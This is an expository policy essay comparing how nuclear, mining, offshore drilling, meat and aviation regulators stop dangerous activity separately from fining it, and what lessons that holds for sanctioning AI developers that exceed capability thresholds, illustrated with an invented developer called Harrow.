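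Suppose one generator fails at 8 a.m. on Monday. The operator must check by 9 a.m. that grid power is available, and repeat the check at least every eight hours. By 8 a.m. on Tuesday, it must either establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault or start that generator to test it. It must get the failed generator working by 8 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the failure.

If the repair succeeds on Wednesday, the reactor keeps running. If it fails, the operator has six hours from the Thursday deadline to stop the nuclear chain reaction. The operator must then bring the plant to cold shutdown, with the coolant below 200°F, by 8 p.m. on Friday. The operator gets this extra time because cooling a large reactor too quickly can cause other problems.

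The time allowed shrinks as the plant loses more protection. If the second generator failed on Tuesday, the operator would have two hours to restore one of the two. If the plant also lost one of its grid connections, the operator would get no repair period and would have one hour to start preparing for a shutdown.

A rough calculation shows what the deadline achieves. Let $\lambda$ be the daily chance of losing grid power, $q$ the chance that the remaining generator then fails, and $t$ the number of days without the first one. The chance of losing all these sources of power during the repair is about

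$$\lambda \times q \times t.$$

Suppose the plant loses grid power once in 30 years and the remaining generator fails one time in 20. The chance of losing both is about 1 in 73,000 during a three-day repair and about 1 in 7,300 during a 30-day repair. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator might let the plant run through a short repair but not a long one, even though the same equipment is missing.

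An operator has the same 72 hours whether the generator broke because of neglected maintenance or bad luck. The NRC can investigate any neglect afterwards, so the reactor can be made safe without waiting for the result. The NRC occasionally lets a plant run past a deadline, but the operator has to justify the request.

### Fines depend on conduct

The NRC (2026) put the current version of its Enforcement Policy into effect on 27 February 2026. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the agency's chairman, Wright, voted for the draft of this version with small edits. The draft deliberately separates fines from shutdowns. The NRC does not want a fine to put an operator out of business or make it less able to run safely, so it uses an order when it intends to suspend or end an activity.

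The NRC sorts violations into four severity levels and considers fines for the top three. Level I violations caused serious safety or security consequences, or could have. Level II covers significant consequences and Level III moderate ones. Level IV violations are less serious but still more than minor. The NRC typically puts a willful violation at Level III or above, even if the same violation would rank lower had it not been willful.

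The maximum fine has been \$372,240 per violation per day since January 2025. The NRC left it unchanged for 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. For a power reactor, the NRC has usually set the starting penalty at roughly the full amount for a Level I violation, 80 percent for Level II and 50 percent for Level III. At the current maximum, these would be about \$372,000, \$298,000 and \$186,000.

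The NRC then looks at how the operator behaved. An operator that had another serious violation in the previous two years would normally pay nothing for a Level III violation if it found the problem itself and corrected it promptly and thoroughly. It would pay the base amount of \$186,000 if it did only one of these, and twice that if it did neither. An operator with a clean recent record can normally avoid a fine for an accidental Level III violation just by correcting it well.

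The NRC can also treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. It reserves this for violations of at least Level III where the operator knew about the problem and had a clear opportunity to correct it. Twenty days at the maximum penalty would total \$7.4 million. It is unclear whether California could count days this way under SB 53.

In practice, the NRC rarely fines a power reactor for an ordinary technical lapse. It considers fines mainly where a violation caused actual harm, was willful or hindered the NRC's work. Failing to report something can count as hindering its work, which makes sense because the system relies heavily on operators to find their own faults. The NRC took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024 across all nuclear activities, including the use of radioactive material in hospitals and elsewhere, according to Morgan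 Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

### Colored findings and the risk of core damage

The NRC handles most technical lapses at power reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors rate each finding green, white, yellow or red, from least to most important to safety. A finding doesn't have to involve a violation. Under the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2019), an operator could receive a finding for failing to meet a standard it had set for itself. An AI regulator could use the same approach when a developer breaks a voluntary promise.

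The colors depend, where inspectors can calculate it, on how much a lapse increased the plant's core damage frequency. This is the estimated chance per year of an accident that badly damages the reactor's fuel. An increase of less than 1 in a million is green, up to 1 in 100,000 is white, up to 1 in 10,000 is yellow, and anything above that is red. The duration matters too. Suppose a faulty pump raises the frequency by 1 in 5,000 per year while it is out of service. If it is out for three days, the average increase over the year is

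$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{3}{365} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6},$$

which is white. If it is out for 37 days, the increase is about 1 in 49,000, which is yellow.

The NRC combines the findings with performance figures that operators report every quarter and assigns each reactor to a column of its "action matrix". The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) gives the current version.

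| Column | What puts a reactor there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green results only, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other white results | An extra inspection of how the operator diagnosed the problem |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader inspection, and possibly an independent review of the plant's safety culture |
| 4 | One red or more than one yellow result | An extensive inspection and written commitments; the NRC may order a shutdown |
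| 5 | The NRC judges performance unacceptable | The reactor may not operate |

In May 2026 the NRC stopped moving reactors out of the first column for white findings that operators identify themselves. This gives operators another reason to look for faults. It could also lead them to claim credit for problems that inspectors were about to find, so someone still has to check who found each one. But the NRC has approved changes to its routine inspections that cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent, Morgan Lewis reports.

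Core damage frequency also serves as a general goal. The NRC commonly uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark, but a reactor whose estimate rises above this doesn't automatically have to shut down. The estimate comes from a model of thousands of possible failures, not a direct measurement, and engineers can reasonably disagree about it. The NRC uses such estimates to decide which problems matter most, and measurements and equipment checks to decide when operators must act. Koessler and colleagues proposed much the same division for AI.

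### When the regulator loses confidence in the operator

The action matrix can lead to a shutdown even if no pressure, temperature or piece of equipment is outside its limits, because the NRC may conclude that it can't trust the company to run the plant. Under the draft policy that Wright approved, the NRC may demand an immediate shutdown if a violation leaves the public without adequate protection, or if the operator's controls failed so seriously that its ability to provide that protection is in doubt. The NRC can make an order effective at once if public safety requires it or the violation was willful. The operator can then ask for a hearing.

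Neither ground requires an imminent catastrophe. The NRC can act when protection is inadequate, without predicting when an accident will happen. Under this test, a regulator could have stopped Harrow's release as soon as it learned that the pathogen filter didn't work.

The NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. The company needed about two years to change its management and retrain its staff before the first reactor restarted. In 1988 the NRC also fined the company \$1.25 million and fined individual operators.

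This shutdown was protective, since sleeping operators can't respond to an accident. But the company was to blame for it, and it lasted far longer than replacing a few staff would take. Anyone running another plant would have taken it as a warning. When the fault lies in a company's management, protecting the public and punishing the company can look very similar, but the conditions for restarting help distinguish them. Requiring new management and evidence that it works is protective, while adding six months because the conduct was disgraceful would be punitive.

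These conditions also need to be specific, or the regulator could prolong the shutdown at will. When a reactor reaches the fourth column, the NRC writes to the operator listing the actions that will let it leave. The reactor stays in that column until inspectors confirm the actions are complete, even if the operator has closed every original finding. The NRC says real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. It has a separate oversight process for reactors already shut down over poor performance, which it used at Davis-Besse in Ohio before that plant restarted in 2004.

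### Britain and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Britain separates stopping from punishing by leaving criminal penalties to the courts. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can direct a plant to shut down under its site license, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to restart. To seek a criminal fine, ONR has to prosecute the operator. Short of prosecution, its inspectors can give advice, require improvements by a deadline or prohibit a dangerous activity. To decide how to respond, they start from the gap between the actual risk and the level the law permits, then consider factors such as the operator's record.

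Two British cases show how independent the decisions to shut down and to punish can be. In 2018, EDF Energy found more cracks in the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland than the safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years, until ONR accepted a new safety case and let it restart in August 2020, but there was no prosecution. In 2024, a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in northern England, £332,500 for cybersecurity failings after ONR prosecuted it, while the site kept operating.

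The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for governments to adopt, recommends a graded approach in *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016). A regulator's response should match the violation's importance for safety, from a recorded verbal warning through written warnings and penalties to the loss of a license. The IAEA also wants regulators to have criteria for stopping an activity, and any inspectors stationed at a site to have authority to act if a serious event is imminent.

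A graded system can thus always require a shutdown for some violations. A minor paperwork violation may deserve only a warning, but exceeding a safety limit means a shutdown every time. The IAEA's approach gives little support to shutting a plant down for every violation, or to letting an operator pay a fine and keep running in an unsafe condition.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

An AI regulator should decide separately whether an activity can safely continue and whether the developer deserves a penalty. The regulator may have to make the safety decision within hours, using evidence about the model and its safeguards. The penalty decision also requires evidence about what the developer knew, which could take months to gather. If the regulator has to finish the penalty inquiry before it can stop the activity, the public bears the risk in the meantime.

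In Harrow's case, the regulator would have stopped the service until the filter passed its test. It would then have considered a fine for releasing the model without a working filter, and a larger one if Harrow had hidden the failed test. Paying the fine early wouldn't have brought the service back sooner.

A repair period could work for safeguards that fail after a release. If a filter that had passed its test stopped working, the developer might have 24 hours to fix it or switch off the affected function. Harrow shouldn't get this grace period, because its filter had never worked. Similarly, US operators generally can't start up a reactor while required equipment is out of order unless the specifications make an exception or a risk assessment supports starting up.

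The process for setting reactor limits is also worth copying. A reactor operator drafts its own limits, as AI developers do now, but needs the regulator's approval before they take effect or change. A similar rule would have stopped Harrow from redefining "substantial" help. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognize a weak limit, and approving each new framework could be slow. Reviewing limits would still be easier for the regulator than writing every one from scratch.

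The comparison is weakest on measurement. Instruments monitor a reactor's pressure continuously, and engineers broadly agree on what the readings mean. A developer tests a model's capabilities from time to time, and a better test may reveal abilities that an earlier one missed. Reactor designers can also use a safety analysis to estimate the margin between the automatic shutdown and the limit. An AI developer can set an early-warning level below its capability threshold but has much less basis for knowing how far below is enough.

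Stopping also does less to a model than to a reactor. Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction and lets the plant cool, although operators still have to remove the remaining heat. A model is just as capable after being switched off, so the developer can make it safer to use only by improving the safeguards or changing the model itself. A stop that lasts a fixed number of days might therefore achieve nothing unless the developer or the authorities use the time to test the model or prepare for it.

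Stopping an AI service may also push its users to a competitor with weaker safeguards and give rival developers time to get ahead. A nuclear regulator can mostly ignore such side effects, because other reactors don't become more dangerous by supplying a closed reactor's customers. These effects would be a reason to apply the same limits to every AI developer, and they would make a stop less protective in a country that can't regulate the rivals.

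The NRC's power over restarts ultimately comes from licensing. A company can't run a reactor without a license, so the NRC can keep a reactor closed without winning a lawsuit. No US law requires a comparable safety license for a frontier AI model. Unless legislators create one, or give an agency a separate power to stop a model, a state will probably have to persuade a judge to keep a model switched off until its developer has fixed the safeguards.

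## How mines, oil platforms, meat plants and aircraft makers are stopped

Regulators outside nuclear power have other ways to stop dangerous work. A federal mine inspector can order miners out of a tunnel immediately. The US Department of Agriculture can halt a meat plant by withdrawing its inspectors, since the plant can't legally sell meat they haven't passed. These powers are easiest to use when an instrument can measure whether a limit has been exceeded. A mine's operator and its inspector can both check a methane reading, but no instrument measures whether an aircraft factory is well run or whether an AI model is dangerous.

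### Methane limits in coal mines

Coal releases methane, which can explode when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 percent of the air. eCFR's *Actions for excessive methane* (30 CFR 75.323) requires US coal mines to take specific actions at concentrations well below that range. At 1.0 percent in a working place, or in the fresh air flowing to it, the mine must switch off machinery in the affected area and adjust the ventilation at once. No other work may go on there until the reading falls below 1.0 percent. At 1.5 percent, the mine must cut the power at its source and withdraw everyone except the few people the law lets stay, chiefly to fix the problem.

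The methane limits are looser in the return air, which carries gas away from the miners. At 1.0 percent the mine must improve ventilation but can keep working, and at 1.5 percent people must withdraw. A mine can skip the 1.0 percent step if it moves at least 27,000 cubic feet of air a minute, monitors methane continuously with an alarm, and keeps spreading rock dust, which stops coal dust from exploding. Extra safeguards therefore allow a mine a higher limit, much as they let an AI developer continue above a capability threshold, but the mining rule is far more precise about which safeguards are enough.

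Reaching 1.0 percent methane is not an offense. One company cited the policy manual of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the mine regulator, on this point. It did so in a case before FMSHRC, the commission that hears disputes between mines and MSHA. In another FMSHRC case, a company called Bowie had found more than 1 percent methane. When the inspector arrived, Bowie was cutting power to a machine and hanging curtains to redirect the air, and he testified that these were the proper actions. Harrow did roughly the same in May, when it secured its model's weights.

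A methane reading depends on where it is taken. Miners must measure at least 12 inches from the roof, walls and floor. Methane is lighter than air, so it normally collects near the roof, but in a case decided by FMSHRC (1997), an inspector found more of it near the floor because ventilation curtains were lying there. He issued an order under a section of the mining law meant for repeated, serious neglect.

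In some non-coal mines, mining must stop on the affected airways when methane reaches 2.0 percent in the passages that drain gas from worked-out areas. Under MSHA's *Actions at 2.0 to 2.5 percent methane in bleeder systems*, the mine then has 30 minutes to lower the level before most people must leave. At 2.5 percent, they must leave immediately.

### Withdrawal orders and repeat violators

The methane rule requires the mine operator to stop work without waiting for an inspector. If the operator doesn't act, an inspector can issue a withdrawal order, which clears the affected area. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 allows these orders for an imminent danger, even if the operator has broken no rule. It also allows them when an operator misses the deadline for correcting a violation or repeatedly commits violations through serious neglect. The order takes effect at once, and the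 operator can challenge it afterwards. For most violations, the inspector instead issues a citation with a deadline, and MSHA adds a fine.

The same act has a tougher rule for mines with a pattern of serious violations. If an inspector finds another serious violation within 90 days after MSHA notifies a mine of such a pattern, the inspector must order people out of the affected area. Each further serious violation brings another order until an inspection of the whole mine finds none. A violation that would bring only a citation at other mines can therefore stop work at a mine with this pattern.

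The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that MSHA had never successfully used this power in more than thirty years. MSHA first gave mines a warning and time to improve, and it counted only final violations, so a company could delay the sanction by contesting its citations. The Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia received a warning in 2007 and improved enough to avoid the sanction. Its record then worsened, but a computer error kept it off the next list of likely candidates. In April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners. Inspectors had issued dozens of withdrawal orders at the mine in the previous year, which presumably dealt with the hazards they found but hadn't changed how the company ran the mine.

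MSHA first put mines under the pattern rule in 2011. In 2013 it abolished the warning stage and stopped waiting for appeals to finish. By its own count, the number of mines with the worst records fell from 51 in 2010 to 12 in 2014. This drop is encouraging but not very strong evidence for the rule, because MSHA had also begun surprise inspections of problem mines, coal production was falling, and some mines with one terrible year would have improved anyway.

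An AI law that punishes repeat breaches of a safety threshold more severely would need to specify when a breach counts. If it counts only after the last appeal, a developer could train several new models before its second breach counted.

### Warnings and shut-ins on oil platforms

Inspectors from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates US offshore drilling, use a published list of possible violations. BSEE's *National Office PINC List* (2015) assigns each violation a warning, a component shut-in or a facility shut-in. After a warning, the operator must fix the problem by the date on the notice. According to BSEE, a component shut-in takes the faulty equipment out of use until the operator corrects it, and a facility shut-in stops the whole platform.

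In the list's 2004 entries, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated drilling before BSEE, told inspectors to give a warning if an operator hadn't checked a safety device. If an operator began major maintenance on a well without written approval, they were to order a component shut-in, whether or not anyone was in danger. The purpose, according to MMS's *Guidelines to the National PINC List*, was to make inspections fair and consistent. Operators can look up the sanction in advance, and an inspector who is friendly with the crew has less room to be lenient.

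Inspectors still have some discretion, because many entries allow all three sanctions. Under the guidance, they should shut in a whole facility only when there is an immediate danger to the entire platform or its crew and they can't safely isolate the faulty part. This is close to the least-restrictive rule that California's panel recommended for AI, but an offshore inspector can shut down a component without any such emergency.

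An operator has 60 days to appeal but must obey in the meantime, according to a notice issued by BSEE (2016). A BSEE fact sheet states that the bureau can add a fine if the operator misses its deadline or if the violation threatened serious harm to people or the environment. BSEE's *Incidents of Non-Compliance (INCs)* lists the 2016 maximum as \$42,017 per violation per day. As in nuclear regulation, the fine is separate from the shut-in.

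An inspection checklist can't help with a danger that isn't on it. The Minerals Management Service inspected the Deepwater Horizon rig on 1 April 2010 and found no violations. Nineteen days later the well blew out, killing 11 people. The crew had misread a pressure test, a mistake that an inspector with a checklist couldn't have caught on an earlier visit.

The government then suspended deepwater drilling by 33 rigs, whether or not their operators had broken any rule. A federal judge blocked the suspension in June because the Interior Department hadn't adequately justified such a broad halt. The department issued a new one in July with fuller reasons and lifted it in October. An AI regulator that halted every developer after one company's accident would probably face a similar lawsuit, and would need evidence that the others shared the problem.

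A list like BSEE's would suit the parts of a safety framework that an inspector can verify. Harrow's missed test might bring a warning with a deadline of a few days. Releasing the model without a working filter would bring a component shut-in, which could mean blocking all biology questions if Harrow could do so reliably, or switching off the service if not. The list would be much less useful for deciding whether the model gave "substantial" help.

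### The Salmonella limit that couldn't close a plant

In 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, set limits on Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. At most 7.5 percent of raw ground beef samples could contain it, a figure based on the national average. A plant that failed three consecutive sets of tests would lose its inspectors and have to stop operating.

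Requiring three failures protected plants from bad luck. Each set had 53 samples, and a plant passed with five positives or fewer. Suppose exactly 7.5 percent of a plant's beef carried Salmonella. With $X$ as the number of positives, its chance of failing one set would be

$$P(X \geq 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{53}{k}\, 0.075^{k}\, 0.925^{53-k} \approx 0.20.$$

If the sets were independent, the chance of failing all three would be about $0.20^3$, or less than 1 percent. But this protection also meant that a plant far over the limit could keep selling beef for months.

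Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas grinder, was such a plant. In its first set, which began in November 1998, 47 percent of samples were positive, and in its second, 20.8 percent were. The company objected that its own tests on parallel samples showed only 7.5 percent. FSIS agreed to delay the third set because it thought Supreme had committed to installing a hot-water system, but withdrew the extension when it learned that the company was only considering one. In October 1999, with the third set also going badly, FSIS gave Supreme six days to show that its controls were adequate. The company didn't, and nearly a year after the first test FSIS was ready to withdraw its inspectors. Supreme sued the same day, and a judge stopped the agency from acting.

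The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against the agency in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001). The department had relied on a law under which inspectors must reject meat prepared in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The court read "rendered" to mean that something harmful had to happen to the meat inside the plant. Supreme said the Salmonella was already in the beef it bought. FSIS had tested only the finished product, so it could not compare Salmonella levels before and after processing.

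The department replied that a high Salmonella level was a proxy for poor controls in the plant. But it admitted that the result also depended on the raw meat, and the court held that this part of the law didn't let it regulate raw meat. The department also couldn't rely on Salmonella spreading in the grinder. Normal cooking kills Salmonella, so the law didn't treat it as harmful in itself in raw beef. The court stressed that the standard failed because it regulated how the plant bought its supplies, not simply because it measured Salmonella.

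The department lost the power to close a plant for exceeding the standard, CIDRAP News reported in *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001). It kept testing, and two failed sets now led to an in-depth review of the plant's safety system, according to Food Engineering. Agriculture Secretary Ann Veneman said the department could still close a plant that broke the law's other requirements. Supreme gained little from its victory because it had filed for bankruptcy in 2000 and was in liquidation by the time of the ruling.

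A capability threshold for AI is also a proxy, and some developers could use Supreme's defense almost unchanged. A company that adapts another company's open model could say that the model could already help with a pathogen when it downloaded the weights. A statute can prevent this argument by letting the regulator stop any developer that continues past the threshold without the required safeguards, wherever the capability came from. If the law only lets the regulator stop "unsafe development practices", the regulator would have to argue that a test result proves such practices, which is roughly the argument that failed in *Supreme Beef*.

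The court did not dispute an earlier decision upholding a rule that made processors heat smoked fish, because that rule governed how a plant processed its fish, not the condition of the fish on arrival. A required safeguard may therefore be easier to defend than a limit on a test score. Clear statutory wording matters even more now because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

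### Grounding the 737 MAX and slowing its production

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but it can't measure an aircraft's failure rate directly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, compared with perhaps one under the published limit. The FAA warned pilots about the problem and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

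A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA prohibited MAX flights three days later, after China and the European Union had acted (FAA, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community*, 2020). The two crashes killed 346 people, and the grounding lasted 20 months (FlightGlobal, 2020). Before an existing plane could fly again, the FAA (2020) required corrective work, and airlines had to train their pilots and complete maintenance. The order lifting the grounding set no fixed date for each plane's return.

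The next grounding was much shorter. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the following day. It had 40 of them inspected, studied the results and approved an inspection process for all 171 on 24 January, according to FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Investigators found that four bolts had been missing from the plug. A mechanic can check for bolts in a few hours, whereas fixing the 2019 problem required new software, testing and training.

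Boeing's factory was harder to judge. A six-week audit found failures in process control, parts handling and product control, and the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan. Meanwhile the FAA (2024) refused to let Boeing expand MAX production until it was satisfied that the company had fixed its quality problems. This capped output at 38 planes a month. The cap was a useful middle course between a fine and a shutdown because Boeing could keep building and selling planes but could not speed up.

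It's hard to know how much the cap changed. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing's output in 2024 was well below 38 a month, so the cap did not constrain production for much of that time. The FAA allowed 42 a month in October 2025 and still reviewed the next increase, though some outlets described the cap as lifted. In May 2026 the agency supported a rise to 47 after Boeing had tested its lines at that rate, according to AviationPros (2026). CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) reported that by late October Boeing had not yet stabilized production at 47 and was planning for 52 in the second half of 2027.

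In November the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's plant in Everett, Washington, where the company has a new line. The FAA still had to finish an audit before Boeing could deliver planes from that line or speed up production, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

The fines were small by comparison. During the first grounding, the FAA (2019) proposed \$3.9 million because Boeing had installed substandard parts on about 133 aircraft. The FAA (2020) proposed another \$1.25 million over pressure on staff who did safety work on its behalf. After the door plug blowout, the FAA (2025) proposed the legal maximum, \$3,139,319, for hundreds of quality violations, for presenting two unairworthy planes for certification and for similar pressure on safety staff. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread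 safety violations* (2026) reported that Boeing paid in January 2026, but that the public learned of it only in September, when the agency told Reuters.

Senator Richard Blumenthal called fines like Boeing's a "cost of doing business", according to *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure* (Tolomia, 2026). If a MAX sells for an illustrative \$50 million, the \$3.1 million fine was about 6 percent of the price of one plane. A production cap that reduced output by four planes a month would delay \$200 million in sales each month. Boeing would eventually recover most of that from its backlog, but the cap would still hurt it far more than the fine once it was able to build faster.

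The FAA had also tried making part of a penalty conditional. Under a 2015 settlement, Boeing could owe up to \$24 million more over five years if it failed to improve its quality and certification processes, Fortune (2015) reported. Both fatal crashes happened between the settlement and 2021, when the FAA collected \$5.4 million of that amount.

A regulator could similarly cap an AI developer's growth, for example by limiting how many copies of a model the developer runs while it proves that a repair works. This might suit risks that grow with the number of copies, such as agents escaping from tests. It would do little to reduce the risk from Harrow's model, since a single user could cause a disaster with it.

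### Which limits an instrument can read

Methane is the clearest example of a limit that an instrument can measure. Many offshore requirements are nearly as clear, since an inspector can see whether a log is missing or a valve fails, but deciding how severe a violation is takes judgment. A laboratory can detect Salmonella reliably, yet the agency, the company and the court disagreed about what the result showed. Mechanics could check Boeing's bolts, but the FAA had to judge whether the factory was ready to increase production.

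Most AI capability thresholds require judgment too. Two competent evaluators could run the same tests on Harrow's model and disagree about whether its help was "substantial". Other AI limits are easier to check, because records should show how much compute a developer used, whether it ran a test on time, whether a filter passed and whether a new model began work on its successor before day fourteen. A regulator could attach automatic stops to these limits, as the methane rule does. For capabilities, it would need officials who have the authority to decide quickly and can defend the decision afterwards, because an accident could happen before the proof was as clear as a gas reading.

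| | Coal mines | Offshore drilling | Meat plants | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators measure | Methane in the air | Equipment, records and approvals | Share of samples with Salmonella | Crash evidence, inspections and factory audits |
| Instrument or judgment | Instrument | Mostly direct checks; severity needs judgment | Laboratory test, but the cause needs judgment | Some direct checks; mostly judgment |
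| Who can stop work | The mine must; an inspector can | An inspector | FSIS, by withdrawing inspectors | The FAA |
| How fast | At once | On notice, even during an appeal | Nearly a year in *Supreme Beef*, then blocked | Three days after the second crash in 2019; one day in 2024 |
| Lesser sanctions | Ventilation changes, citations, fines | Warnings, component shut-ins, fines | Noncompliance reports, reviews | Production cap, fines, corrective plans |
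| Known results | Fewer repeat violators after 2010, cause uncertain; the pattern rule went unused for decades | Consistent sanctions; the checklist missed Deepwater Horizon's danger | The court struck down the closure rule; testing continued | Planes returned after repairs; the cap's own effect is unclear |

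## The argument for shutdown as the only sanction

Federal inspectors can stop a mine, an oil platform or a meat plant, but they also have warnings, fines or reviews for lesser breaches. A shutdown-only rule for AI would remove the milder options. The argument for it has four premises, which come mostly from legal economics and from people who want hard limits on AI:

1. Money cannot compensate for some of the harms that a threshold guards against.
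2. A developer can treat a fine as the price of exceeding the threshold.
3. A fine cannot take more than the developer is able to pay.
4. A single line leaves developers and regulators less to bargain over than a scale of penalties.

If all four are true, a regulator should stop any activity that exceeds a threshold, and legislators should not give the regulator a milder alternative.

### Harms that money cannot repair

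An oil company can compensate a fishing town for a lost season, but not the people it kills. After human extinction, there would be no one to compensate and no court to enforce payment. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, therefore rejects any system that waits for a danger to materialize. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) argues that developers should have to show beforehand that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) make a similar case for strict limits on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. They cite the view that even a small chance of a catastrophe from runaway agents is intolerable.

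The best objection is that exceeding a threshold is different from causing the harm. Harrow, the invented developer, quite possibly hurt nobody by releasing its model without a working filter. A regulator would be fining it for adding to a risk, and a regulator can put a price on that risk. Suppose an exceedance adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, which is 100 deaths on average. At an illustrative \$10 million per life, a \$1 billion fine would make the developer take the whole risk into account. Nuclear regulators also accept small risks of irreparable harm, for example when they let a reactor run for 72 hours with a broken generator.

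But setting the right fine requires an accurate estimate of the risk. If the real chance were 1 in 100, the right fine would be \$100 billion, and no one can currently estimate AI risks well enough to tell which chance is correct. A regulator can stop the activity without that estimate. This is a good reason to stop a release that lacks its safeguards against mass death, but not to stop a company because it filed a report late.

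### When a fine works as a price

A price is what people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) builds a theory of law on this distinction. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* illustrates it with traffic offenses. Many drivers think of a parking ticket as the cost of a convenient space, and judges rarely raise the fine for repeat offenders. But judges readily raise the penalty for repeated drunk driving, because no one should be able to buy the right to drive drunk. A developer that thinks of fines as prices will exceed a safety threshold whenever doing so earns more than the fine.

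The best-known evidence that a fine can become a price comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. For the first four weeks, the two economists only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centers then introduced a fine, while the other four served as a control group. A parent who came more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child (about \$2.70 at the time), on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. After twelve weeks the centers dropped the fine.

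Before the fine, the six centers each averaged 8 late pickups a week. They averaged about 16 while the fine was in force and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The control group's average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and admit that they can't distinguish between them with their data. Parents may have seen the teacher who stayed late as generous and tried not to take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted. Or, because their contract didn't mention lateness, parents may have feared that the center would eventually do something serious, such as expel the child. The fine then led them to think 10 shekels was the worst they would face, and they still thought so after the center dropped it.

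If the information explanation is right, a law that only imposes a capped fine could have the same effect on AI developers, because they would learn from it the worst that can happen to them. A law that starts with fines and ends with a shutdown would not have that effect, because developers would still face the equivalent of expulsion. The experiment is therefore some evidence against relying on fines alone, but hardly any against graduated penalties that end in a shutdown.

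A day-care center is also very different from an AI company. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and the fine they studied was small. At the time, the fine was 75 shekels for illegal parking and 1,000 for running a red light. The effect may not be very robust either. When other researchers described a similar situation in an online survey, respondents said they would come late less often if there were a fine.

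A laboratory experiment suggests which people the effect depends on. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants had to pay the partner a fine for this, and others did not. On average the fines made no difference, but socially minded participants broke the agreement more often when there was a fine, and self-interested ones broke it less often. When the fine went to the experimenters instead of the partner, the socially minded participants complied more.

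A company that cares only about profit should behave like the self-interested participants, so a fine should discourage it at least slightly. Fines on AI developers also go to the state rather than to the people at risk, which makes it harder to see them as fair payment for the danger. The effect is more plausible inside a company, where an engineer who objects to a release on safety grounds may find it harder to win the argument once a lawyer has estimated the fine at \$1 million.

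Supporters of a shutdown-only rule can accept all of this. Even if a fine changes no one's morals, a developer can treat it as a price as long as the fine is less than what it earns by exceeding the threshold.

### Fines on a company that earns \$178 million a day

In August 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than \$65 billion a year. The figure came from one unnamed source, so it may be wrong, but it gives an idea of how large a developer the fines have to influence. Revenue of \$65 billion a year is

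$$\frac{\$65{,}000{,}000{,}000}{365} \approx \$178 \text{ million a day},$$

or about \$7.4 million an hour.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Compared with revenue of \$65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | \$1 million | About 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, a later violation | \$3 million | About 24 minutes |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill), a later violation | \$3 million a day | 1.7% of daily revenue |
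| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | \$1.95 billion | About 11 days |

The day-care fine was about 0.18 percent of the average Israeli's gross monthly salary, while California's \$1 million fine is about 0.02 percent of this developer's monthly revenue.

A developer deciding whether to exceed a threshold would compare the fine with what it gains by doing so. Suppose that releasing a model 30 days before its safeguards are ready raises this developer's revenue by 5 percent, or \$267 million. Under the New York bill, it would owe \$3 million a day, or \$90 million in total, and would still be \$177 million ahead before subtracting running costs. Under current California law, it might owe \$1 million.

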